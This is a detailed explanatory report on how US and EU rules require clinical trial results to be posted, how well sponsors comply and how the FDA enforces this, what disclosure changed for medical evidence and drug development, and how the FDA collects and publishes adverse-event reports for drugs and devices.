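- The participant table counts how many people started and finished in each group. A reader can see whether patients were dropping out of the drug group.
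- The baseline table compares the groups' ages, sex and other characteristics before treatment. If the drug group was healthier from the start, it should be visible here.
- The outcome tables give a result for every primary and secondary measure, together with the number of people analysed. If the company left people out of the analysis, it must explain why. It must label any measure that it added afterwards as post hoc.
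- Three further tables cover harm. One lists all serious adverse events, another lists milder events that affected more than 5 percent of any group, and the last counts deaths from any cause.

In a trial with 300 people in each group, the company must list a mild side effect only if it affects at least 16 people in one group. Each type of serious event gets its own row, even if it happened only once.

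The company must also submit the results of any statistical test it planned and carried out, and of any test it has already made public. Another field shows whether the company has an agreement restricting an outside investigator from discussing or publishing the results. NIH staff may check the submission for errors and inconsistencies, and if they find any, the company has 25 days to address them.

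The posted results are summaries and don't include records of individual patients. In a 2024 letter about its enforcement, the FDA cautioned that people generally cannot judge a product's safety or efficacy from one trial's registry entry alone. The agency may receive far more data when a company applies for approval.

The company submits the protocol and the statistical plan, with their approved amendments, along with the results. These documents give readers a second way to check whether the company changed its measures, but only after the trial is over. The company itself redacts personal details and commercial secrets before submission, using the definitions in FOIA and a related criminal statute. This arrangement is generous to companies, given that the EMA rejected most of the commercial redactions they proposed.

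### Delays and exemptions

The migraine company can postpone posting its results if the FDA had not approved the drug for any use before the primary completion date. To do so, it must certify before June 30, 2025 that it intends to continue developing the drug and is seeking approval or may seek it later. The results are then due 30 days after either the FDA approves the drug for the use studied or the company has gone 210 days without resubmitting a withdrawn application. The delay can last no more than two years from the date of certification, so if the company certifies just before its deadline, it can keep its results private until the middle of 2027, three years after the primary completion date.

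The rule is stricter for a new use of a drug already on the market. The manufacturer must have applied for approval of that use or plan to apply within a year, and an FDA rejection starts the 30-day period for posting results. For a wholly new drug, neither a rejection nor a decision to abandon the drug before applying brings the deadline forward. Results from a failed drug can therefore stay private for the full two years, even though the failure makes them less useful to competitors and possibly more useful to patients in similar trials.

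A sponsor can also ask NIH for extra time for good cause, and can ask more than once. A full waiver requires extraordinary circumstances and an explanation of why it is consistent with protecting public health or is in the interest of national security. The government must report each waiver to Congress within 30 days and mark it on the trial's record.

As a further concession to device makers, registrations of trials of new devices are hidden from the public. This prevents rivals from learning about a device in development, but it also removes the registry's main check, since outsiders cannot notice that results are overdue for a trial they have never heard of. The sponsor must still include the main registration details with the results when they fall due, so even a trial of a device that never reaches the market should eventually become public.

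The third concession is the exemption for phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Companies value it because disclosing these studies would reveal what they are working on years before a product is ready. But some of the most dangerous surprises occur in early trials. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure in the first human test of an antibody called TGN1412. The expert group that investigated learnt of an unpublished test about ten years earlier, in which a person had reacted badly to a somewhat similar antibody. Publishing that result might not have prevented the disaster, since the antibodies differed, but the exemption would still allow a sponsor to leave such a result unpublished today.

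### The European portal

Since January 2023, sponsors have had to apply for permission to run new drug trials in the European Union through a single portal, the Clinical Trials Information System, so no new drug trial, including phase 1 trials, can lawfully start there without a record. Sponsors must submit a summary of results within a year of the trial's end, whatever the outcome, plus a version for lay readers. The European reporting period can start later than the American one, which runs from the last measurement of the primary outcome rather than the end of the trial.

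At first, sponsors could defer publication of many documents on the portal, in some cases until seven years after a trial ended. The EMA removed that option for most trials on June 18, 2024. Sponsors now protect commercial information mainly by redacting it, and the public sees the rest much sooner. But the EMA also shortened the list of documents it publishes. Phase 1 trials keep more protection, including later publication of their results.

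American law still lets a company withhold all results for a period. Under the revised European rules, the company identifies which passages are sensitive. This takes more work for each document, but readers can see how the company designed the trial without waiting for the drug's approval.

### How many sponsors comply

When the law requires sponsors to post trial results, researchers can count the trials whose results are missing. They began doing so soon after the American requirement took effect. In *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that the law very probably covered and that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors had posted results within a year for 13.4 percent of them, and for 38.3 percent by September 2013.

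Those figures overstated the number of violations, because many sponsors had a lawful reason to wait. To correct for this, the researchers examined a sample of 205 trials by hand. They estimated that within five years, about 80 percent of industry-funded trials had either reported results or had an acceptable reason for delay. The share was about half for NIH-funded trials and lower still for trials funded by other government bodies and universities.

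*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results came due under the 2016 rule between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors met the deadline for 40.9 percent and had submitted results, on time or late, for 63.8 percent. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

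The most recent count is from April 2026, when the FDA announced that 29.6 percent of studies that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the mandate had no results submitted.

| Count | Trials | Results submitted on time | Results submitted at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (2015) | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues (2020) | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
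| FDA (2026) | Number not published | Not published | 70.4% |

The counts in the last column use different methods, so the apparent progress may not be real. Anderson and colleagues included trials with lawful delays, and sponsors have had more time to post results that were due several years ago than results that became due last month. The FDA did not announce which years its analysis covered or how many of the missing results were for drugs and how many for devices. Its figure also doesn't separate late results from timely ones, so the share of sponsors who met the one-year deadline must be lower than 70 percent, perhaps much lower.

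Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, blamed companies for hiding unfavourable results and mentioned their share prices as a motive. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), by two lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, says that in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who is responsible, or a sponsor that no longer exists. Their clients have an interest in that explanation, but the audits partly support it. If share prices were the main cause, universities should report more reliably than companies, but they report less reliably. Large sponsors report more reliably than small ones, which also fits the lawyers' explanation, since large sponsors can afford staff who work only on reporting.

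None of these counts compares the missing results with the published ones, so they cannot rule out that some companies suppress bad news. The reason results are missing makes little difference to patients, but it matters to regulators, who may only need to remind a sponsor who forgot but will probably have to threaten one who is hiding a failure.

Follow-up appears much better for studies that the FDA has specifically asked for. RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on a *JAMA Network Open* article about studies that the agency required, or companies promised, when it approved a drug. Companies had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and the great majority of the results were public. The count included results published anywhere, which is an easier test than meeting the registry's deadline. Still, in these cases the FDA knows exactly which study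 it expects and from whom, and the company has a product on sale to protect.

### Why the FDA has rarely gone beyond a letter

The FDA enforces the mandate in three steps, set out in its *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* (2020). It first sends a "pre-notice" that describes the possible violation and gives the sponsor 30 days to act. If the agency finds that the sponsor still hasn't complied, it issues a formal notice of noncompliance, posts it online and sends it to NIH to include in the trial's record. The sponsor then has another 30 days before it faces fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to FDA training slides, and the amount rises with inflation. In theory, another year's delay could cost more than $3.6 million.

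The agency rarely goes past the first step. In April 2026, Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices sent since 2013 and eight notices sent since 2021. The first notice went to Acceleron Pharma over a kidney cancer trial, more than 13 years after Congress passed the Act. The FDA's public table of these notices still listed no fines in July 2026. The eight recipients were two doctors, an Italian research foundation and five companies, none of them a major drug company.

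In February 2023, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to issue at least 250 pre-notices a year, send formal notices to sponsors who ignored them, and fine those who still refused to comply. The FDA replied a year later, in the same 2024 letter, with its fullest explanation of why it had not fined anyone.

One reason is that identifying a violation takes work. Software can flag trials that look overdue, but the FDA told UAEM that no algorithm reliably identifies which trials the law covers. Staff have to read confidential applications and find out whether the sponsor has already submitted results that NIH has not posted yet. The 2016 rule's exemptions and delays add to this work, since each adds a question that someone must answer before accusing a sponsor.

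Fines take even more work. The FDA has to prove the violation, arrange for witnesses and go before an administrative judge if the sponsor contests the case. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court. The agency has to weigh this work against other uses of the same staff, such as reviewing inspections of companies that run trials. It also said, citing a 1985 Supreme Court case, that it has discretion over whether to pursue a penalty, so a group like UAEM has little chance of forcing it to act.

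The FDA also argued that its letters work. Sponsors had resolved all five of the notices it had issued by December 2023, which left no one on that list to fine. That is a fair defence of how it handled those five cases, but a weaker one of the policy as a whole, because most late sponsors never got a letter. AGG's *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024), a law firm's bulletin, counted 39 pre-notices in 2023. At that pace, and with one trial per letter, the agency would need more than 75 years to reach the 3,000 trials it flagged in 2026. At UAEM's figure of 250 a year, it would need 12. Records that UAEM obtained under FOIA also showed that pre-notices often came long after the missed deadlines.

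The FDA also said in its letter that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations, which seems inconsistent with the 29.6 percent it announced two years later. The likely explanation is that the agency mostly inspects sponsors who have applied to test or sell a product. Those sponsors have a strong reason to keep their records in order, since many applications must include a certificate that the sponsor has met the registry's requirements. A company that has dropped a drug, or a doctor whose trial ended years ago, has no pending application to lose. The FDA therefore has the least leverage over sponsors of abandoned products, whose results are more likely to be disappointing.

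When the government funds a trial, NIH can also withhold grant money from the institution until it submits the missing results. A 2022 audit by the health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had submitted results on time for 35 and late for 12, and had submitted nothing for 25. The auditors found that NIH had taken little action and had continued to fund researchers who had not reported.

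On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not completed NIH's quality checks. This step comes before the pre-notice and took less work, because the FDA was not alleging violations and its staff did not first have to establish that the law covered every trial. The agency has not published how many recipients then submitted results.

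The FDA has continued formal enforcement at its earlier scale. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October. The FDA had earlier sent Duchesnay a pre-notice about the trial. With the eight notices in the July table, that makes at least ten in under six years.

### Public lists of late trials

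The FDA agreed to one of UAEM's requests, to publish its pre-notices, but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, in the trade press. Before that, the agency's website had shown only the formal notices, so the public could see only a handful of the sponsors it had contacted.

Outsiders had already built a much longer list. Since 2018, researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute have run a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that uses ClinicalTrials.gov data to identify overdue trials and rank sponsors by their record. It shows how many days overdue each trial is, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has collected. The site was still updating in November 2026. Nobody could build the same list for adverse events, because companies cannot register them in advance.

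Publicity seems to prompt some institutions to act. UW Clinical Trials' *FDA releases their first public Notice of Noncompliance to a Principal Investigator* (2021), from a university office that helps researchers with the registry, reports that press articles naming late sponsors created a sudden sense of urgency. The university set up a central service that cleared its overdue records by 2020, before the FDA had issued any formal notice. A university depends on its reputation with donors, patients and NIH, and its managers can order a department to comply. A small company that has run out of money has less to fear from bad publicity.

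The Oxford site went online in February 2018, but DeVito and colleagues, who worked on it, found no improvement in sponsors' overall reporting between July 2018 and September 2019. Compliance might have been worse without the site, but publicity alone did not get most sponsors to comply in that period.

Public lists also contain mistakes that only the regulator can correct. The Oxford researchers cannot read the confidential applications that FDA staff use to decide whether the law covers a trial, so they may accuse a sponsor that had no duty to report results. They also cannot list a trial that nobody registered, or a device trial whose registration is still hidden. The lists are most useful for finding cases with little staff time. An agency that says it lacks the staff to search for late sponsors could start with the names at the top and check those by hand.

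## What trial disclosure changed for medical evidence and for companies

To find out whether unpublished trial results differ from published ones, researchers need a second record of the trials. The FDA has one for approved drugs, because a company seeking approval must report the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the later stages of testing in patients. The agency also receives the protocols before these trials begin, so a company cannot easily hide a failed trial or switch its main outcome measure. The FDA posts its staff's reviews of approved drugs online.

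### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) used these reviews to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and compared its conclusion with the FDA's.

| FDA's verdict | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive despite the FDA's verdict | No article |
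|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, and 48 of them (94 percent) appeared to succeed. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51 percent) positive.

The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The effect size here is the average difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by how widely patients' scores vary. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 percent higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent. The drugs still beat the placebo when the researchers included the unpublished trials, so selective publication had misled doctors mainly about the size of the benefit. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit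 the negative results or journals had turned them down.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up with the same title, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47 percent) had articles that agreed with the FDA, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The follow-up counts 4 of 37 older negative trials as openly reported, while the original article counted 3 of 36.) The gap between the two effect sizes fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

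The remaining bias came from two drugs. Journals published both of vilazodone's successful trials and none of its five failed ones. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a combined article, which used a different method to account for patients who dropped out and reported a positive result. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the articles agreed with the FDA on every trial.

The trials listed in the follow-up also suggest that registration helped. All 22 trials with a public registry number were published in a journal, although two appeared only in the misleading desvenlafaxine article. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published. But some of those eight may have started before companies routinely registered trials, and attitudes were changing at the same time. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but they accept that lawsuits and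 publicity about antidepressants might have led to much of the improvement anyway. Their sample is also small and covers only whether the drugs worked, not whether they were safe.

### Results before and after registration

If researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the data, more trials will appear to succeed. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this effect in 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH (*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*). Nearly all trials of this size are published, so unpublished trials were unlikely to distort the comparison.

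Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease, so researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of the 25 if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

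Kaplan and Irvin say that the comparison cannot prove cause. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so registration cannot have shaped their original plans, though it may have prevented later changes.

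Some other explanations for the drop in success rates fit the data poorly. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo barely changed. Success rates also fell among trials whose main outcome was death, a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. About half of the early ones succeeded, compared with only one of the 21 later ones. The drop therefore isn't explained by the many early trials that measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival.

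*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) studied a related bias with a stronger design, comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Simply comparing company trials with independent ones can mislead, because companies may fund trials of better drugs or choose weaker competitors to test them against. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

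Her main sample was 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved. Companies tended to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and early results sometimes look better by chance. Adjusting for a drug's age reduced the advantage by about a sixth. Differences in dose, trial length and patients enrolled explained almost none of the advantage.

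Unpublished trials seem to explain much more of the manufacturers' advantage. When Oostrom added the 77 for which she had results to her sample, counting each once, the advantage fell by 20 percent. Many more were probably missing, since her sample contained results for only 23 percent of the 163 registered antidepressant trials that met her criteria. When she assumed that about three trials were missing for every one in her sample, and that they resembled the 77, the advantage fell by about 90 percent. That figure depends heavily on these assumptions, and she treats it as a rough calculation.

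The advantage was significantly smaller in trials published after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though that evidence is weaker because only 12 percent of the treatment groups came from registered trials. Congress passed the results mandate in 2007, so Oostrom cannot separate the effects of registration, publishing results, and a general change in attitudes.

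Registries also let researchers look for signs of tampering. Trials usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. If companies were adjusting their analyses to get below 0.05, unusually many results should fall just under it.

In 2020, the economists Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani checked whether the main results of phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov clustered just past the threshold for statistical significance. They found no cluster overall, but the number of results jumped at the threshold in phase 3 trials run by small companies. Phase 3 trials were also more likely than phase 2 trials to have significant results. Among large companies, almost all of this difference arose because they dropped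 drugs that did badly in phase 2, but this explained only part of the difference among small companies. The rest might reflect tampering or unfavourable results that small companies never posted. Small companies might also use information that is not in the registry to choose which drugs to continue.

### Rosiglitazone

Public results can also reveal a danger that no single trial was large enough to detect. The best-known case is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. After the 2004 settlement over its antidepressant Paxil, the company posted summaries of its trials online, including many that had never appeared in a journal. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician there, used these summaries to look for heart problems.

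A meta-analysis published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2007 combined 42 trials with nearly 28,000 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher for patients on rosiglitazone than for those in the comparison groups. GlaxoSmithKline had given the FDA its own similar analysis in 2006, so the regulator already knew of the possible risk. The journal article brought the risk to public attention, and sales of the drug fell sharply.

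The evidence was thin, however. The 42 trials recorded only 158 heart attacks, and most were short studies of blood sugar that were not designed to measure heart attacks. The margin of error ran from a 3 percent increase to a 98 percent increase. The summaries also did not show when each patient fell ill, which ruled out some of the usual statistical methods.

Regulators took six years to reach a settled view. The FDA added a warning about heart attacks in late 2007. In September 2010 it restricted rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, and the EMA recommended suspending sales in Europe. The FDA also ordered an independent review of RECORD, a trial GlaxoSmithKline had designed to study heart risk in about 4,400 patients. After that review, the agency concluded in 2013 that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attack compared with standard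 diabetes drugs, and it lifted most of the restrictions. A separate warning about heart failure remained.

Nissen and Wolski therefore asked a reasonable question, but the FDA later rejected their answer. Without the register, outsiders would have struggled to raise the question, because they would have had far fewer trials to combine. Publishing the summaries also led to an alarm that may have been false. The alarm reduced the company's sales and may have led some patients to stop taking a drug that suited them. The episode had a lasting effect on other companies too, because in December 2008 the FDA began asking the makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not greatly increase the risk of heart disease.

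### Learning from rivals' trials

Drug companies also object that a results mandate discourages research. If rivals can read the results of a trial that a company paid for, the company may run fewer trials or wait for somebody else to run them first. Economists have tested this by studying how companies behaved after the 2007 Act and the 2016 rule.

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,537 drug projects, each testing one new drug for one disease, at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. On average, companies suspended 11 percent of projects each year. After the Act, the yearly chance of suspension was about 4.7 percentage points higher, allowing for differences between companies and projects.

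The researchers also compared diseases, because other changes around 2007, including the start of a financial crisis, could have affected suspensions. For some diseases, universities ran many of the trials and already had a reason to disclose them, because medical journals had required registration since 2005. For others, companies ran nearly all the trials and had kept more of their work private. If disclosure caused the suspensions, suspensions should have risen more in this second group.

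A typical increase in the companies' share of trials (20 percentage points) was associated with a small rise in the suspension rate, of 4.9 percent or about half a percentage point a year. It was also associated with a 6.5 percent fall in the number of new projects.

Hsu and colleagues argue that companies learned from each other's failures. Before the Act, a company was less likely to suspend a project after rivals had suspended theirs, presumably because it faced less competition. After the Act, this tendency weakened or reversed, mainly among companies whose own drugs had made little recent progress. Companies short of money also reacted more strongly. Listed companies seem to have invested more effectively too, since their spending began to follow their investment opportunities more closely.

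This explanation seems to depend on companies having a full record of failures, which they did not get. Until the 2016 rule took effect, companies did not have to post results for drugs that the FDA had never approved, and those were the failures rivals would most want to study. Sponsors also missed most of the early deadlines. Companies may still have learned from registered trial designs, voluntary postings and failed trials of approved drugs.

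The 2016 rule is a better test because it covers those failures too. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared company trials before and after the rule took effect in 2017. They found that the rule mostly increased disclosure of unsuccessful trials. The share of phase 2 trials with results public within two years rose from 60 to 75 percent for unsuccessful trials and from 85 to 92 percent for successful ones.

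Development also slowed. The median phase 2 trial lengthened from about 700 days to about 900. Before the rule, companies followed nearly 70 percent of phase 1 trials with another trial within a year; afterwards, they did so for fewer than half. Phase 2 cancer trials that had been running for two years averaged about eight active sites (the hospitals and clinics that enrol patients) before the rule and fewer than four after it.

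The researchers explain the delay with a simple model of two companies with similar drugs, each of which can run a trial now or wait. If the drugs are similar enough, one company's result is a good guide to the other's chances, so each would like its rival to go first and pay for the experiment. Waiting becomes more valuable as the rival's result becomes more likely to be made public. In some versions of the model, society does best with less than full disclosure, because waiting delays useful drugs.

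Companies appear to use their rivals' results in this way. They were more likely to start a phase 2 trial after a rival's drug with the same biological mechanism succeeded, and less likely after one failed. The pattern reversed for drugs that competed in the same area of medicine but worked differently, because a rival's failure left more of the market open. After 2017, companies were also less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. This pattern did not appear before the rule, which makes it the most direct evidence that companies were waiting for results.

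It is less certain how much of the extra 200 days the rule caused. The changes in trial length and number of sites come from before-and-after comparisons, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs or new technology could have contributed. Many trials that began in 2018 and 2019 were also still running when COVID-19 disrupted hospitals.

Disclosure also changed how companies raised money. A private company can keep more secrets than one listed on a stock exchange, which is a reason to stay private, but a requirement to report trial results removes part of that advantage. Aghamolla and Thakor (2022), in *Do Mandatory Disclosure Requirements for Private Firms Increase the Propensity of Going Public?*, found that private drug developers more exposed to the 2007 Act became significantly more likely to sell shares to the public.

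### Who bears the costs

When a company posts a failed trial it paid for, its rivals save the cost of repeating it. Most companies both publish and read results, so some of these losses and gains cancel out over time. The exception is a small company with one drug, which may reveal its only important result before it can use anyone else's. Left to themselves, companies would publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to others. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that companies hold back trial results after a competitor's drug wins approval.

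Manufacturers also lose sales that relied on incomplete evidence. Oostrom estimates that if regulators and doctors fully discounted the advantage that drugs show in company-funded trials, the FDA would approve about 10 percent fewer psychiatric drugs and doctors would write 8 to 18 percent fewer prescriptions for them. These lost sales are a weak reason for secrecy, because patients and insurers would stop paying for benefits that the drugs do not provide.

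Trial disclosure helps some patients and may harm others. People who take existing drugs or volunteer for trials gain from more accurate evidence, but people with diseases that have no good treatment may lose if companies start fewer projects or start them later. These losses are hard to see because nobody can identify the patients whom an abandoned drug would have helped.

Hsu and colleagues tried to measure both effects. Drugs that entered trials after the 2007 Act drew about 49 percent fewer reports of serious adverse events each year than earlier drugs, after adjusting for time on the market. The reports don't show how many patients took each drug, so the newer drugs may simply have had fewer patients. For the world's 20 leading causes of death and disability, the researchers estimated that 7.6 million fewer years of healthy life would have been lost if the diseases where drug development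 slowed most had improved as much as the others. They also linked safer drugs to a gain of 10.2 million years.

Neither number is reliable enough to settle the argument. Both compare the burden of disease in 2000 and 2016, and changes in wealth, public health and older medicines over that period affected far more people than drugs that entered trials after 2007. The researchers leave the overall effect on welfare open. Their calculation also omits the benefit that the antidepressant studies measured, which is that doctors can learn how well a drug works before prescribing it.

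## How the FDA collects and publishes adverse-event reports

Once a product is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports from companies, hospitals, doctors and patients to learn whom the product has harmed. It publishes most of what it receives, naming the product and manufacturer but not the patient or doctor.

### A drug report, from the doctor to the database

Suppose a man in Ohio starts taking a new cholesterol drug and is hospitalized six weeks later with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. On June 1 his doctor phones the manufacturer to report it. The drug's label warns only of raised liver enzymes, which show up in a blood test.

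The company has to decide whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. Under eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the government's online copy of the rule for drug makers, an event is serious if it kills the patient, puts them at immediate risk of death, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Some events that needed treatment to prevent such an outcome also count. An event is unexpected if the label doesn't list it. The rule gives the example of hepatic necrosis, which is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, because necrosis is more severe. The company can't avoid the duty by arguing that the drug's chemistry made liver damage predictable.

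The man's illness meets both conditions, so the company must report it by June 16, 15 days after it first received the information. The deadline is the same for events that happen abroad or are described in a medical journal. If the event occurs in a study of a drug already on sale, the company has to send a 15-day report only if it concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused the event.

The report identifies the patient by a code and gives his age, sex and weight. It describes the illness in a short narrative, with test results and medical history, and lists the dose, the treatment dates, the lot number and any other medicines he was taking. It also records whether the illness eased when he stopped the drug or took less of it, and whether it came back when he started again, which help show whether the drug caused it. The company must also give the FDA the doctor's name, address and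 phone number.

The FDA says it classifies each event in its database with a standard term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). One doctor may write "liver necrosis" and another "death of liver tissue", but a search for the standard term should find both.

The company must then investigate. If a biopsy result arrives in July, the company has another 15 days to send it to the FDA. If the hospital won't answer, the company must keep a record of its attempts to reach it. Every follow-up carries the original case number, so the FDA can add the biopsy to the first report instead of counting a second patient. To reduce double counting further, a distributor named on the label can send its reports within five days to the company that holds the approval, instead of to the FDA. Also, if the FDA forwards a doctor's report to the company, the company sends back only new information.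 Duplicates can still arise if the doctor writes to the FDA and the patient's wife phones the company, because each report may start a separate case.

If the man's only reaction had been raised enzymes, the company could have waited for its next periodic report. For a drug approved more than three years ago, that report normally covers a year and is due 60 days after the anniversary of approval, so the FDA might not hear of the case for about 14 months. If a patient abroad had the same mild reaction, the company would not have to include it.

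The public can see the drug, the standard term for the illness, the outcome and basic details such as age and sex. The FDA is not allowed to release the hospital's name or anything that shows where the event took place. The quarterly files that researchers download also leave out the narrative, which outsiders have had to request under FOIA.

Under *Sec. 600.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse experiences* of the Code of Federal Regulations, vaccine makers send similar 15-day and periodic reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

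### A device report in MAUDE

Reports about medical devices go into a database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). The FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a vein, stops working in a hospital and the patient dies. The hospital must report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send its own report within 30 days of learning of the death, or within five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA's database, MAUDE, doesn't show which reports fall under the shorter deadline. An importer must also report the death, and a nurse may choose to. Each report gets its own record, so a single death can appear in MAUDE four times.

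The FDA's 30-day deadline is long by international standards. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026) compares the rules in five jurisdictions and finds that device makers in the European Union and Canada have 10 days to report a death. Japan generally allows 15.

Device makers have more room for judgement than drug makers. They must report a death or serious injury when they have information reasonably suggesting that the device may have caused or contributed to it, whereas a drug maker usually has to report an event whatever it thinks caused it. Device makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This could apply to the stopped pump even if the nurse had noticed in time. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4.4 million manufacturers'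 reports from the database, of which nearly two-thirds concerned malfunctions.

Outsiders can read a good deal more about a device event than about a drug event. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a record can include:

- the manufacturer's name and address, and the device's brand, model and lot number
- a narrative of what happened, and the manufacturer's own account of its investigation
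- codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient
- the patient's age, sex, weight and race, unless these would identify the person.

The FDA replaces trade secrets and confidential commercial information with "(b)(4)" and personal details with "(b)(6)", the numbers of the FOIA exemptions that cover them. Follow-up reports add text to the existing narrative and keep the same record number.

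The codes make millions of records searchable, but they can be uninformative. In an October 2026 tally from openFDA, the agency's public data feed, the most common device problem was an incorrect or imprecise reading, with 250,506 reports. The third most common code was for adverse events in which nobody had identified a problem with the device or its use.

A search limited to reports labeled "death" will miss some patient deaths. Under the FDA's instructions, a report should not count as a death if the reporter doesn't believe the device played a part, even if the narrative mentions that the patient died. Everhart and colleagues also note that reporters often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive.

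Researchers have to remove duplicates themselves. *National Analysis of Adverse Events Involving Distal Radius Plate Systems*, a study of metal plates for broken wrists, removed them by matching report numbers and record keys. This method removes repeated copies of a report, but it can't match a hospital's report to the manufacturer's report of the same event, because each report has its own key.

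### Who must report and who may

| Reporter | Drugs | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must report serious, unexpected events within 15 days and most others periodically | Must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, or five working days if urgent |
| Distributor or importer | Must report serious, unexpected events if its name is on the label | Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the manufacturer, and malfunctions to the manufacturer |
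| Hospital | May report | Must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer |
| Doctor, nurse or patient | May report | May report |

Vaccines are an exception to the last row, because a 1986 federal law requires health workers to report certain events after vaccination.

Manufacturers send more than 95 percent of device adverse-event reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). But a company often learns of an event only because a doctor or patient chose to mention it, so even the reports that companies must file by law often depend on voluntary reporting.

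### Why the FDA names companies and hides reporters

In 1993 the American Medical Association told the FDA that worries about confidentiality were discouraging many doctors from reporting adverse events. Some state laws contributed to the problem by requiring manufacturers to reveal in court who had reported an event or suffered it. Medtech Insight reported that FDA commissioner David Kessler said the agency planned to override such laws, and the FDA issued a rule in 1995.

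eCFR's *§ 20.63 Personnel, medical, and similar files* bars the FDA and manufacturers from revealing the identity of a voluntary reporter, or of anyone else associated with an adverse event, in response to a "request, demand, or order". The rule covers manufacturers because a lawyer could otherwise get the names from the company during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents. The lawyer can still seek the report, but the company must remove the names. No state may require or permit more disclosure than the federal rule does.

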